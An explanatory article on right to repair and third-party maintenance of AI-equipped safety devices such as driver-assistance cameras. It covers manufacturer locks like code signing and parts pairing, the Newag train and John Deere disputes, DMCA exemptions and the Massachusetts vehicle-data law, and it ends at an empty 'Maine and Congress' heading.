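# Right to repair and third-party maintenance of safety-critical AI systems

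## What repair means for a device that contains AI

The right to repair is the principle that people who own a product may fix it themselves, or take it to a repairer of their choice, without asking the company that made it. Campaigners have sought it mainly for cars, phones, household appliances and farm machinery. It now also matters for products in which people's safety depends on a machine-learning model, a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Examples include cars that brake for pedestrians, hospital monitors that raise alarms and robots that move among workers. The manufacturer, which designed the device and placed it on the market, often controls the software, passwords and instructions needed to repair it. An independent repairer, a person or firm that services devices without the manufacturer's authorisation, may therefore be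 unable to finish a repair despite having the skill to do it.

### Replacing a windscreen

Many cars have a camera behind the windscreen for driver assistance systems, which brake, steer or warn while a human remains responsible for driving. For the original Model 3, Tesla's *Windshield (Vehicles with 2nd Generation or Later Autopilot) (Remove and Replace)* (2026) lists 1.80 hours of labour and 56 numbered steps for replacing the windscreen. Nearly all the steps are mechanical. The technician removes trim, sun visors and the camera, cuts through the old adhesive with a wire, lifts the glass out with an assistant, lays a fresh bead of urethane about 8 mm wide and 13 mm high, and sets the new glass in it.

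Two steps near the end differ because they involve the car's sensors and software. The technician checks the camera's pitch, the angle at which it points up or down, as part of calibration, which means measuring and correcting how a sensor's output maps to the world. If the new glass came with a new temperature and humidity sensor, the technician must also reinstall the car's firmware, the stored software that runs its hardware, even though that sensor has nothing to do with steering or braking.

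When the camera itself has failed, replacing it involves more software work than mechanical work. Tesla's *Camera* (2026), which covers the Model 3 built from 2024 on, allots 0.42 hours (about 25 minutes) for the job. Four small screws hold the mount in place. After installing the new camera, the technician unlocks the gateway (the computer that guards access to the car's internal networks), clears the stored calibration, runs a routine that updates the camera, and checks the pitch. The customer then drives manually for up to 100 miles while the car calibrates itself, and Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance features are unavailable until calibration is complete.

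Camera calibration varies by manufacturer. I-CAR, a US training organisation for the collision-repair trade, distinguishes static calibration, in which the technician sets up targets in front of the parked car, from dynamic calibration, which is done while driving on the road. Some cameras need both. A technician who calibrated a 2019 Honda CR-V for FenderBender's *Lights, action, camera* needed only the static procedure, and warned that the steps might not apply to the next model year.

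A workshop can also skip the calibration without triggering a dashboard warning. FenderBender's *The Window of Opportunity* (2025) describes a 2023 Acura Integra with a new windscreen, no fault codes and no warning lights. The glass installers had left the camera plugged in and hanging by its wiring while they worked, a trick used in the trade to prevent warnings. The camera still needed calibrating. A slightly misaligned camera produces a sharp picture, but the software then misjudges where objects are.

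### The parts of an AI device

A device that contains AI processes signals in stages. Sensors such as cameras, radar or electrodes on a patient's skin turn what they measure into numbers. Firmware reads the sensors and passes the numbers to the trained model, which converts them into an estimate, such as the probability that the shape ahead is a pedestrian. The estimate also depends on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers, often many millions of them, set during training. *AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers freeze the parameters when they deploy the model. After that, the model does not keep learning in the field, and changing it means loading new parameters.

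Decision thresholds determine when the device acts on the model's estimates. A car might brake, for example, once the estimated probability of a pedestrian has stayed above 0.9 for three camera frames in a row. Lowering that figure makes the car brake more often for shadows, while raising it makes the car brake later for people. A threshold may be a single number in a file, which makes it far easier to alter than the model, but it is no less important to safety.

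Many designers put separate safety controls around the model, using ordinary code that limits what the model's output can do. One example is openpilot, driver-assistance software that the company comma.ai publishes as open source. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that a small separate processor sits between the computer running the software and the car. A variable on this processor, "controls_allowed", determines whether it passes control messages to the car. Switching on cruise control allows the messages through. Cancelling cruise control blocks them, and pressing the brake pedal always blocks them immediately. The car's own limits on steering commands add further protection, provided that developers use only the commands its manufacturer designed for driver assistance.

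This separation matters for repair because someone can replace the model and leave the driver's override intact. But it protects against only one sort of failure. A gate can block a command that should not go through, but if an altered model no longer recognises cyclists, it sends no braking command for the gate to pass.

### Five levels of intervention

Work on such a device can reach to five depths, from the bracket that holds the camera down to the parameters of the model.

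| Level | What the worker needs | What can change in the device's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a part | A part that meets the specification, a manual, tools; on some devices the manufacturer's approval of the part | Nothing, if the part matches; the quality of sensing or actuation, if it does not |
| Calibrating a sensor | Targets or a suitable road, a diagnostic tool, the procedure for that exact model, credentials | Where the device places the things it detects |
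| Installing the manufacturer's update | The update file, a connection, credentials | Whatever the manufacturer changed |
| Changing settings or writing a patch | Credentials for settings; for a patch, source code or a reverse-engineered substitute, a way to load it, and tests | Thresholds, limits, alarms, overrides |
| Retraining the model | The weights, training data, training software, computing power, and tests of the old behaviour as well as the new | Any response of the model, including ones that nobody meant to touch |

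Replacing a part is the most familiar kind of repair, but the AI raises the standard that the part must meet. A car's windscreen, for example, becomes an optical component when a camera looks through it, and Tesla warns technicians that stains or residue on the glass in front of the camera may hinder Autopilot features.

From calibration onward, a repairer needs access to the vehicle's software as much as skill. Tesla sells diagnostic software and service information to outside workshops by subscription, and Vehicle Service Pros' *Tesla diagnostics* reports that an owner can authorise an independent workshop to use additional service functions for up to one week. Tesla can also change what a repair requires by updating its software. Updating the new camera on the Model 3 used to require a laptop running Tesla's diagnostic program, but from software version 2026.8.6 a technician can do it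 through the car's service mode.

A worker who installs the manufacturer's update can choose when to install it but not what it contains. Many devices enforce this limit with code signing, a cryptographic check that lets a device run only software approved by the holder of a secret key. The update may change the device's behaviour a great deal, but the manufacturer wrote the change and had the chance to test it.

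When a repair involves changing settings or patching software, the repairer supplies the new content. Volunteers and firms that build their own versions of openpilot have had to decide which edits to rule out, and one such group, sunnypilot, lists them in *Prohibited Safety Modifications*. The list forbids weakening the parameters that govern how the system monitors the driver's attention, and any change that stops the brake pedal from disengaging control of the car's speed. Either could be a very small edit. Where no source code is available, a patch starts with reverse engineering, which means examining a finished program to work out how it functions. The manufacturer of the Fisker Ocean, an electric car, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, less than a year after the first deliveries. According to Fortune (2026), the owners' association brought in independent experts to reverse-engineer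 the car's software.

Retraining means changing a model's learned parameters, or weights, with new data. Fine-tuning is a form of retraining that starts from the existing weights and takes less computation. An independent repairer who has the weights but not the original data can fine-tune a model on new examples. Without the manufacturer's tests, however, the repairer has little way of knowing what else changed, possibly including the model's safety behaviour.

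### Servicing, modification and the missing specification

Repair law and safety law both rely on a distinction between servicing, which returns a device to its original specification, and modification, which changes its specification, performance or intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines this distinction in unusual detail. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2024), a webinar on the agency's rules, defines servicing as repair or maintenance that returns a device to the manufacturer's safety and performance specifications and to its original intended use. Work that significantly changes any of these, even to improve the device, is remanufacturing, and whoever does it takes on a manufacturer's legal duties. The FDA classifies each activity regardless of what the firm calls itself, so the same company can be a servicer on one job and a remanufacturer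 on another.

The five levels do not correspond exactly to this distinction. Replacing a part or calibrating a device is servicing if the result meets the specification, but using a part with different characteristics can make the same job a modification. The FDA counts certain manufacturer-authorised updates as servicing, but most other software work is harder to classify that way. The agency considers many software changes likely to be remanufacturing, partly because they can alter a program's architecture and requirements, and partly because traditional statistical methods cannot give the probability that software will fail. Workers can also remanufacture a device by accident if they lack instructions for restoring its original state, so the FDA urges manufacturers to supply servicing instructions, including the testing criteria and the software version.

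Repair assumes that there is a specification to return to. A brake pad has a drawing and a specified material, thickness and tolerances, so a mechanic can check that a new pad meets them. But nobody has written down what a learned model should output for every possible image, and if anyone could, there would have been no need to train a model.

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, makes this more precise. Ordinary artifacts have what philosophers of technology call a normal configuration, the arrangement of parts that engineers commonly agree works best, which serves as the reference for building and maintaining them. Electric kettles have one, or a few variants, but AI systems generally do not. Their designers instead commit to measurable results, such as accuracy above 90% or a false-positive rate of at most 7.5% across demographic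 groups, which many different models can achieve. Ferrario therefore classes retraining as redesign. It may involve new data, another family of models or a redefined task, and sometimes new interfaces or hardware.

This should worry a repairer because two models with the same score can fail on different images. Suppose the old model and the retrained one each classify 91 of 100 test images correctly, so both meet the 90% commitment. Each gets nine images wrong, but the two sets may have no images in common. If the old model failed on faded road signs and the new one fails on people in wheelchairs, the car poses a new risk to wheelchair users at crossings even though its score is unchanged.

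Unlike a worn brake pad, a model is a file that a technician can restore exactly, bit for bit. Restoring it is enough when a storage chip has failed or an update has gone wrong. It does not help when the original parameters are themselves the problem, either because they contain a flaw or because streets, patients or lighting have changed since training. Ferrario regards retraining as essential because accuracy declines as the world diverges from the training data. Keeping such a device in good order can therefore require something that the law would class as modifying it.

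Ferrario's own proposal partly solves this problem. It treats a system as the same system as long as it performs the same function and keeps the same commitments at compatible levels, even if its parameters change. A regulator could similarly judge a retrained device by whether it still does what it had to do before. However, if nobody thought to list a behaviour as a commitment, the device can lose that behaviour without breaching any commitment. Commitments can also conflict. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) points to cases in which developers made a model unlearn part of its training to reduce bias, but lowered its accuracy beyond acceptable limits. Chen and Das, who compare maintaining AI to maintaining cars, count recertification as part of repairing a model and warn that a model can break again after a fix.

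### The dispute

Carmakers say that their limits on access protect vehicle safety, cybersecurity and emissions compliance, according to a Reuters summary from June 2026. Their US trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, maintains in its *Statement on White House Freedom to Fix Memorandum* (2026) that independent workshops already get the same repair instructions, tools and diagnostic codes as franchised dealers. Repair advocates answer that the limits are a way to charge for access. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026), a report by campaigners for repair laws, found that 88% of the mechanics surveyed had turned away a repair in the past year for lack of software tools, and that most of the shops lacked the brand-specific equipment for calibrating driver-assistance sensors. The US Federal Trade Commission also found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' warnings about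 outside repair, according to *Fighting for the Right to Repair* in Communications of the ACM. In a 2023 letter to the state of Massachusetts, the US road-safety agency NHTSA said that it strongly supported the right to repair and that the danger lay in the ability to send remote commands to the safety systems of many vehicles at once. It did not consider independent workshops, or owners working on their own cars, necessarily a greater cybersecurity concern than manufacturers and dealers.

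Much of this dispute concerns the shallower levels. Wiens and colleagues ask for owners' control of the data that cars transmit, an end to secure gateways for regular repairs, freedom for owners to repair anything on their cars, free service information and basic diagnostic software, and a cap on software prices of $100 a month or $1,000 a year per car. None of these five demands mentions weights, training data or the manufacturer's tests. The Federal Trade Commission's finding concerned repair as workshops and owners ordinarily practise it, so it is weak evidence about outsiders who retrain a braking model. The hazards of retraining also give a manufacturer no good reason to withhold the procedure for aiming a camera.

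## How manufacturers lock devices against outside repair

A workshop that has the procedure for aiming a car's camera may still be locked out of the calibration. Manufacturers control repair through a series of locks, most of them in software, and one job can involve several. Each lock prevents some real attack or error but also blocks repairs that a competent outsider could do safely.

### Six kinds of lock

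Code signing uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The manufacturer keeps one secret and builds the other, the public key, into the device. Before releasing new firmware, the manufacturer runs the file through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint. It then uses the secret key to turn that fingerprint into a signature. The device computes the fingerprint of the file it receives and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If a single bit of the file has changed, the check fails and the device rejects the file. With secure start-up, the device repeats the check whenever it powers on. A small program, fixed in the chip at the factory, checks the first piece of software, which checks the next, and so on up to the application that contains the model.

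Code signing catches corrupted files and stops attackers from substituting their own. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek rewrote the firmware of a Jeep Cherokee chip that lacked this protection. They did it over the internet and used the chip to send commands to the brakes and steering. But code signing also blocks an owner's patch for a known fault, and it blocks a retrained model if the weights are part of the signed file. Many devices also reject older versions so that an attacker cannot bring back a fixed flaw, which means an owner cannot undo an update that made the device worse. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, as the maker of the Fisker Ocean did, there may be nobody left to sign a correction.

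An authenticated gateway controls who may send commands through a vehicle's diagnostic port. On older cars, any tool plugged into the port could reach the internal networks. On many newer ones, the gateway lets most tools read fault codes but requires credentials for anything that changes the car, such as starting a calibration or reprogramming a component. In a typical design, the gateway issues a random number, the workshop's tool passes it to the manufacturer's server, and the server checks the workshop's account and returns a signed answer that opens the gateway for one session. This stops a thief with a plug-in device from sending restricted commands, but it also stops an honest workshop that has no account or no internet connection.

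Parts pairing uses software to tie a component to one device, so a replacement works fully only after the manufacturer approves it. The device typically stores the component's serial number or a cryptographic key and checks for a match at start-up. Pairing makes stolen parts harder to resell, helps keep out counterfeits, and can prevent a device from using a new sensor before someone has calibrated it. It can also stop a mechanic from fitting a genuine, undamaged camera taken from a scrapped car of the same model. Some surgical instruments have a related lock, a counter that disables them after a set number of uses.

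Many devices keep logs of faults, sensor readings and their software's decisions. Encrypting the logs stops a thief from learning where a driver has been or what a patient's monitor recorded, but it can also stop an outside repairer from reading them. The log may be the only way to tell a failing camera from a model that misreads a good picture, and without it the workshop has to guess which parts to replace.

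Manufacturers can disable vehicles remotely through telematics, the wireless link that carries data and commands between a vehicle and its manufacturer. They can immobilise a stolen tractor, or switch off a faulty steering feature across a whole fleet before owners have responded to a recall. They could also disable a machine because someone else had repaired it. Remote disabling is also a security risk, because an intruder in the manufacturer's systems could send the same command to every vehicle at once.

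Manufacturers also restrict repair by contract. They usually sell the machine but only license its software, on terms that may forbid copying, altering or reverse-engineering it. These terms protect trade secrets and discourage people from sharing untested versions, but they can also leave a hospital that owns a scanner without the right to use the program that finds its faults. According to Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, AdvaMed, the trade body for US medical device manufacturers, has told the US Copyright Office that its members license and sell servicing materials separately from the device.

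### The Newag trains

A dispute in Poland concerns whether the manufacturer Newag hid a repair lock in the software of its Impuls passenger trains. The Lower Silesian Railway, which ran the trains, hired an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), for a major inspection. Trains began failing after outside servicing as early as 2021, according to Hackaday's *Polish Train Manufacturer Threatens Hackers Who Unbricked Their Trains* (2023).

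RailTarget, a railway news site, reports that SPS had two immobile trains in its workshop and tried to tow one out with a third that still ran. The third train also stopped when staff coupled it to the stranded one. Another Impuls failed in much the same way at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half the trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS, which faced a contractual penalty for each day of delay, hired Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers, to find the cause.

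In December 2023, Dragon Sector reported finding undocumented locking code in the trains' control computers. In some versions, the code compared the train's satellite position with the coordinates of independent workshops and disabled the train after it stood at one for ten days. Another version disabled the train after someone replaced a particular component, which is a form of parts pairing.

Newag denies the allegations. According to The Tech Tribune's *Polish Hackers Fix Sabotaged Trains, Face Lawsuits from Railway Giant Newag*, it calls them slander and part of an illegal "black PR" campaign by competitors, and it also demanded that the repaired trains be taken out of service on safety grounds. It then filed suit in Warsaw against SPS and the researchers. Krechetov and Savenkova's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* lists the claims as defamation and gross copyright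 infringement through interference with the trains' software. It also reports that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the downtime, and that Poland's antitrust authorities and prosecutors had taken up the case.

The copyright case opened on 28 August 2024, and Newag asked for almost six million zlotys (about €1.4 million). Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that the company conceded the researchers had not modified the software in the trains. That considerably weakens the safety objection, since trains with unmodified software run on Newag's own code. Railway News' *Hacked Polish Trains* (2025), last updated in May 2026, still describes a legal dispute over allegations, in which the two sides give conflicting accounts of the code.

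If Dragon Sector's account is right, code signing would not have offered protection, because a signature shows who approved a program, not what it does. The case also depended on researchers being able to read the firmware. Without that access, SPS would have been unable to start the trains even with a complete manual.

### John Deere's two repair tools

Deere & Company, the US manufacturer of John Deere farm machinery, let outsiders buy only a weaker version of the repair software its dealers had. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, sued Deere for monopolising repairs. By February, when the complaint was last amended, five states were also plaintiffs.

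Modern tractors and combine harvesters contain many electronic control units, small computers that run functions older machines performed mechanically. Technicians repair these machines with a software tool that connects to the control units, diagnoses faults, and calibrates or reprograms the affected units. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Deere gave the full tool, Service ADVISOR, only to authorised dealers. Farmers and independent repairers could get Customer Service ADVISOR, which lacked many of the key functions. No one else could write a full substitute because Deere did not give toolmakers the technical information that car and truck manufacturers provide.

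Dealers therefore did all of the repairs that needed the full tool, and the FTC alleged that they also gained much other repair work. A farmer whose combine stops during harvest cannot always tell whether the repair will need the dealer's software, and calling the dealer first avoids paying for two visits. One Deere employee wrote that the customer version of the tool would be too expensive for nearly all customers, but that "then we can't be accused of not making it available".

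The FTC and the states also alleged that Deere's warnings about safety, pollution and intellectual property were a pretext. They quoted a dealer who called environmental compliance "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation", and they pointed out that Deere already enabled such repairs in other countries. The plaintiffs chose what to quote, and their claims were never tested at trial. Deere settled in July 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations.

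The settlement requires Deere to give owners and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers. The FTC says these resources will let them read and clear fault codes, reprogram electronic components, pair new parts, restart a machine after an emissions-related shutdown, and search the manuals and troubleshooting solutions that dealers use. The law firm Paul, Weiss also lists calibration and offline diagnostics in *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* (2026). Deere must release all of these resources by the end of 2026, according to the FTC's *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026). It must also release new tools once more than half of its US dealer locations have them, a threshold meant to allow for pilot projects.

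The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires prices to be "fair and reasonable", judged by seven factors that include what dealers pay and what owners and repairers can afford. The order does not cover vehicles designed mainly for public roads, and it transfers no intellectual property. Deere may withhold its dealers' sales and record-keeping systems and any information that it does not distribute outside the company. For engines from one unnamed supplier, Deere must seek the supplier's approval before opening certain functions. It may also require an independent repairer to have the owner's consent. The order lasts ten years, while Deere estimates that an average combine lasts 17.

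The order counts a function as necessary for repair if the machine cannot otherwise work fully "in accordance with factory specifications", which covers servicing but not modification. It also treats independent repairers the same as dealers, so they will get only what dealers have. A dealer can load Deere's software onto a replacement computer without holding the signing key, the source code or the data behind a trained model.

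The order becomes binding when the judge signs it, and the FTC's case page, *Federal Trade Commission v. Deere & Company* (2026), still listed the case as pending in late July. Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. Under the order, Deere pays the states $1 million towards their costs but pays farmers nothing. Farmers' damages come from a separate class action, which Deere settled in April 2026 for $99 million, according to Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers* (2026). The news site 404 Media, in *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*, judged the FTC's repair terms far better than the class settlement's. Deere said it wanted to put farmers first while preserving its ability to support equipment safety, according to Equipment World's *Deere Settles With FTC, 5 States to End Right-to-Repair Lawsuit*.

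### Section 1201 and its exemptions

In the United States, breaking a digital lock to repair a device can be illegal even when the repair itself is lawful. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law against digital piracy, prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Firmware is a copyrighted work, so the ban applies to digital locks on tractors and hospital scanners as well as on films.

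Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office, may exempt certain uses from the ban on circumventing access controls. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021), supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will, more likely than not, hinder non-infringing uses of a class of works over the next three years. Each exemption then expires unless the Librarian renews it.

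The exemption for vehicles covers diagnosis, repair and modification, and extends to boats and farm machinery. The one for medical devices, which dates from 2021, covers diagnosis, maintenance and repair but not modification, so section 1201 lets a car owner break a lock to change how the car behaves but doesn't let a hospital do the same with a device. Work allowed by either exemption may still break safety law, because an exemption lifts only the copyright ban. IP Update reports that in 2024 the Copyright Office also backed access to vehicles' operational and telematics data, but declined to extend the repair exemption to industrial equipment other than machines for commercial food preparation, which left ordinary factory robots without one.

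The exemptions do not allow anyone to sell a tool for opening the lock. Section 1201 has separate bans on circumventing a lock and on trafficking in the means to do it, as *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026) explains. Congress let the Librarian make exceptions only to the ban on circumvention because it wanted to cut off the supply of piracy tools, and a program that unlocks firmware for a mechanic may also unlock it for someone who wants to pirate it. A hospital technician may therefore lawfully break a lock on a ventilator, but a company that sells the technician a program for doing so risks a lawsuit. This makes the exemption most useful to firms that can make their own tools.

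Medical device manufacturers have fought the exemption for their devices since it began. Two of their trade associations sued, and on 1 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them. The opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026), answered a narrow question. The judges held that the Librarian of Congress had reasonably found repair to be fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. Outside servicers use the software to restore a broken machine, keep no copies, and earn their money from labour. The four fair-use factors are the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount used and the effect on its market, so they do not cover whether a repaired ventilator is safe.

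The associations had argued that the software's main purpose was repair, but the court found that they had pointed to no evidence of this in the record. AdvaMed offered such evidence in the rulemaking round that opened in June 2026. According to Gayed, it submitted sworn statements from executives that diagnostic software and servicing documents are separate works from the software that treats or scans patients, and that different locks protect them. Philips and trade bodies for films, music and video games also objected. Trimedx, which services hospital equipment, took the other side and described a repair in which locks left it to choose between the manufacturer's expensive service and a device that did not work.

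The U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical devices, which must go through the full process again (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters must submit their case by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. The new exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

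### The safety case for locks

*Nixing the Fix*, the FTC's 2021 report to Congress, found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions. The restrictions it examined included glue that makes parts hard to replace, limits on the supply of spare parts, and the withholding of diagnostic software. The FTC said its findings rested mainly on public comments and on research it had requested for a 2019 workshop. Manufacturers had every reason to submit their best evidence, so the lack of strong evidence weakens their case. However, *FTC report finds scant evidence to support manufacturer justification for repair restrictions* (Kerwin, 2021), an article in a medical equipment trade publication, noted that the report concentrated on consumer protection. The report is therefore a weaker guide to hospital equipment.

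Manufacturers reply that the greater danger is to cybersecurity. AdvaMed has described its lawsuit as an effort to stop unregulated repair companies from "hacking into life-saving medical devices". The argument applies even to careful repairers. If thousands of workshops hold a powerful tool, criminals can steal it from any of them, and attackers can use the same methods as repairers to get past a lock. A stolen signing key could endanger everyone who drives a particular model of car, whereas a botched brake repair endangers only the people in and around one car.

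This is a good reason to guard signing keys, but a weaker one for reserving diagnostic tools to dealers. Deere's dealers had 1,557 locations in the United States and Canada in March 2023, any of which could have been a target. A manufacturer can give each outside workshop its own credentials, record their use and cancel them after a theft, just as it can for a dealer. MEMA (2024), a trade group for parts suppliers with an interest in the outcome, says that the FTC and the Department of Justice both told the Copyright Office that necessary vehicle data could be opened without added cybersecurity risk. NHTSA's worry is about remote commands, so it doesn't justify stopping a mechanic from pairing a genuine camera by cable.

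Retraining is harder to open up in this way, because a new model needs a signature as well as a session with the gateway. But code signing does not require the manufacturer to be the only signer. A designer can store a regulator's or licensed workshop's public key in the device alongside the manufacturer's, so that the device also runs software that the regulator or workshop has tested and signed.

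## Laws that give independent repairers access

Most repair laws require a manufacturer to offer owners and independent repairers the same parts, manuals, diagnostic tools and repair data that its authorised dealers already have, at a price the statutes usually call "fair and reasonable". This is much less than requiring a second signing key. The Deere settlement imposes the same kind of requirement on one company, while a statute binds every manufacturer of the products it covers. US statutes seldom cover cars, and the only medical devices they cover are wheelchairs and similar mobility aids.

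### What a repair law grants

The Massachusetts law *An Act Relative to Automotive Repair* (2013) requires carmakers to sell owners and independent workshops the same diagnostic and repair information that dealers get, with access by the day, month or year. Carmakers must also sell them tools with the same repair functions as dealers' tools. From model year 2018 on, carmakers' diagnostic systems must work with an ordinary computer and a non-proprietary interface, so workshops don't need a separate device for each brand. In 2014, trade associations for carmakers and repairers signed a nationwide agreement modelled on the act. According to *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a survey of repair laws by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the agreement has served as a de facto national standard.

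The act does not require manufacturers to disclose trade secrets, which it defines broadly enough to include confidential designs, processes and formulas. A braking model's weights and training data would very probably qualify. Manufacturers may also withhold the information needed to reset anti-theft immobilisers and other security modules, which workshops get through a separate secure channel run by an industry body, the National Automotive Service Task Force.

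Newer state laws on electronics differ in what they let manufacturers withhold. Kansas protects source code as well as trade secrets, and Minnesota does not require any disclosure that would compromise cybersecurity. Texas protects trade secrets except when a repair requires them, and Maryland, whose law covers powered wheelchairs, has a similar rule. Even this exception would rarely require manufacturers to disclose a model's weights, because a technician can reload the manufacturer's model file without being able to read or change it.

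Laws like these give independent repairers access to the first three of the five levels of intervention: replacing parts, calibrating sensors and installing the manufacturer's updates. At the fourth level, an independent workshop can change the settings that a dealer's tool can change, but it can't change a braking threshold that only the manufacturer's engineers can edit, and it doesn't get the source code it would need to write a patch. The laws don't give access to the fifth level, retraining, because dealers have no weights, training data or safety tests to share. They also don't give anyone a right to alter a safety function.

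A right to the same access as dealers is also less useful to independent workshops when dealers do less of the repair work. If a manufacturer starts calibrating cameras remotely instead of through its dealers, a workshop's right to the dealers' tools no longer helps with that job. The 2013 act defines a dealer as a business with a franchise agreement, so a carmaker that sells directly to the public, as Tesla does, may have no dealers whose access a workshop can claim.

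### The Massachusetts data law

The 2013 act largely exempted telematics. That exemption mattered more as cars began sending fault codes and other readings straight to their manufacturers, because whoever learns of a fault first can steer the owner towards a particular workshop. Wiens and colleagues describe a warning on a Lexus owner's phone with a button for contacting a Lexus dealer. Chad Bechtel of Precision Tune Auto Care, a repair business, told them that with the same data he could order the parts before calling the customer.

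In November 2020, three in four Massachusetts voters approved a ballot law extending independent repairers' access to vehicle data. *An Act to Enhance, Update and Protect …* covers "mechanical data", defined as any vehicle-specific data used for or related to diagnosis, repair or maintenance. The state's *Motor Vehicle Telematics System Notice Requirement* gives examples such as readings from the airbags, battery, brakes and tyres. Fault codes from a driver-assistance camera would probably count too, but the weights of the camera's model probably would not, because they are the same in every car with that software and so hardly vehicle-specific.

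Starting with model year 2022, a car that uses telematics must have a standardised, open platform that gives the owner this data through a phone app. The owner can let a workshop use the platform for the duration of a repair or another agreed period, and the workshop can send commands to the car's components if the work requires it. Manufacturers may not require repairers to get authorisation before using a car's diagnostic system, unless the authorisation system is the same for all makes and run by an organisation independent of the manufacturers. If a manufacturer wrongly denies access, the owner or workshop can claim triple damages or $10,000, whichever is greater, for each denial.

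Technicians routinely send commands to a car during repairs. They may need to run the anti-lock brake pump to clear air from the lines, or start a camera calibration. The same commands become dangerous when someone can send them remotely to a car on the road.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, sued soon after the vote. It argued that federal vehicle-safety law preempts (overrides) the state law, both because manufacturers could not obey the two laws at once and because the state law obstructed the purpose of the federal one. It said that because no independent organisation ran an authorisation system for all makes, the law in effect barred manufacturers from controlling access at all. Massachusetts replied that manufacturers could comply immediately by switching off telematics in cars sold in the state, as Subaru and Kia had done. According to Seyfarth's *Judge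 Denies Industry Challenge To Massachusetts Data Access Law* (2025), the state also argued that manufacturers could, within months, supply a wireless adapter that plugs into the diagnostic port.

The case went to trial in June 2021, and two years later the court had not ruled. On 13 June 2023 the federal road-safety regulator warned 22 manufacturers by letter that open remote access would let an attacker manipulate steering, acceleration, braking and airbags, possibly in many cars at once (NHTSA, 2023). The regulator concluded that federal law preempted the Massachusetts law and told manufacturers to meet their federal obligations. But it objected to switching telematics off, because the link can help emergency services respond to a crash and lets some manufacturers fix recalled cars remotely.

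The Auto Care Association, which represents independent workshops and parts suppliers, answered that NHTSA had misread the law as requiring unencrypted data and letting anyone send commands. The law's text supports the association on both points, since it calls for secure communication and the owner's authorisation. But it does let workshops send commands, and encryption offers little protection once an attacker has stolen a workshop's credentials.

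On 22 August, ten weeks after its first letter, NHTSA accepted a compromise. It wrote to Massachusetts that manufacturers could give workshops wireless access from close to the car, for instance by Bluetooth, and that federal law would not preempt this approach if they implemented it appropriately. An attacker would then have to get near each car, making it much harder to attack many cars or moving ones. The agency added that manufacturers might need a reasonable period to develop and test the technology. In its reply, attached to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Notice of Transmittal of Letter to National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2023), the state confirmed that short-range access was one way to comply. It also listed cellular and Wi-Fi connections as acceptable, so the two governments still had not agreed that access must be short-range.

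Independent repairers disliked the compromise. The Auto Care Association (2023) said short-range access would not create the level playing field voters expected. In a letter released that December by Rep. Auchincloss's office (2023), lawmakers objected that manufacturers would keep remote access while independent workshops would not, even though NHTSA had said that no party necessarily posed a greater cybersecurity concern than another.

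The compromise of requiring workshops to be near the car barely affects most hands-on repairs, because the car is already in the building when a technician calibrates its camera. It does prevent workshops from detecting a fault remotely and calling the customer first. Reading a fault code remotely is far less dangerous than sending a command, so a law could let workshops read data remotely but require them to be near the car to change anything. The Massachusetts law allows workshops to do both remotely through the same platform.

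In early 2025 the case passed to a new judge, Denise Casper, who dismissed it on 11 February. She found that the Alliance lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim. MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025) quotes her further finding that the Alliance "has not met its burden to prove" that the law obstructed the purposes of Congress. According to Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell*, the decision centred on a limited reading of the statute and the lack of a clear conflict with federal law. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that wide remote access would be safe. Seyfarth also asked whether a manufacturer has denied a workshop access under the law if the workshop can get the same data by plugging in a cable.

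The Alliance appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal courts in Massachusetts and Maine. *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026) describes the hearing on 3 February 2026. One judge said she was "troubled" by the idea that manufacturers might have to give up telematics in Massachusetts to comply. Other judges pressed both sides on the same point, noting that carmakers could still sell cars there but that NHTSA considers telematics important to safety. The judges urged the parties to try mediation and look for a technical solution.

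The state's attorney general declined on 25 February, saying that she could not amend the statute and that mediation would be "unproductive and dilatory". The appeal was still undecided on 24 August 2026 (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026, *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*).

### Maine and Congress

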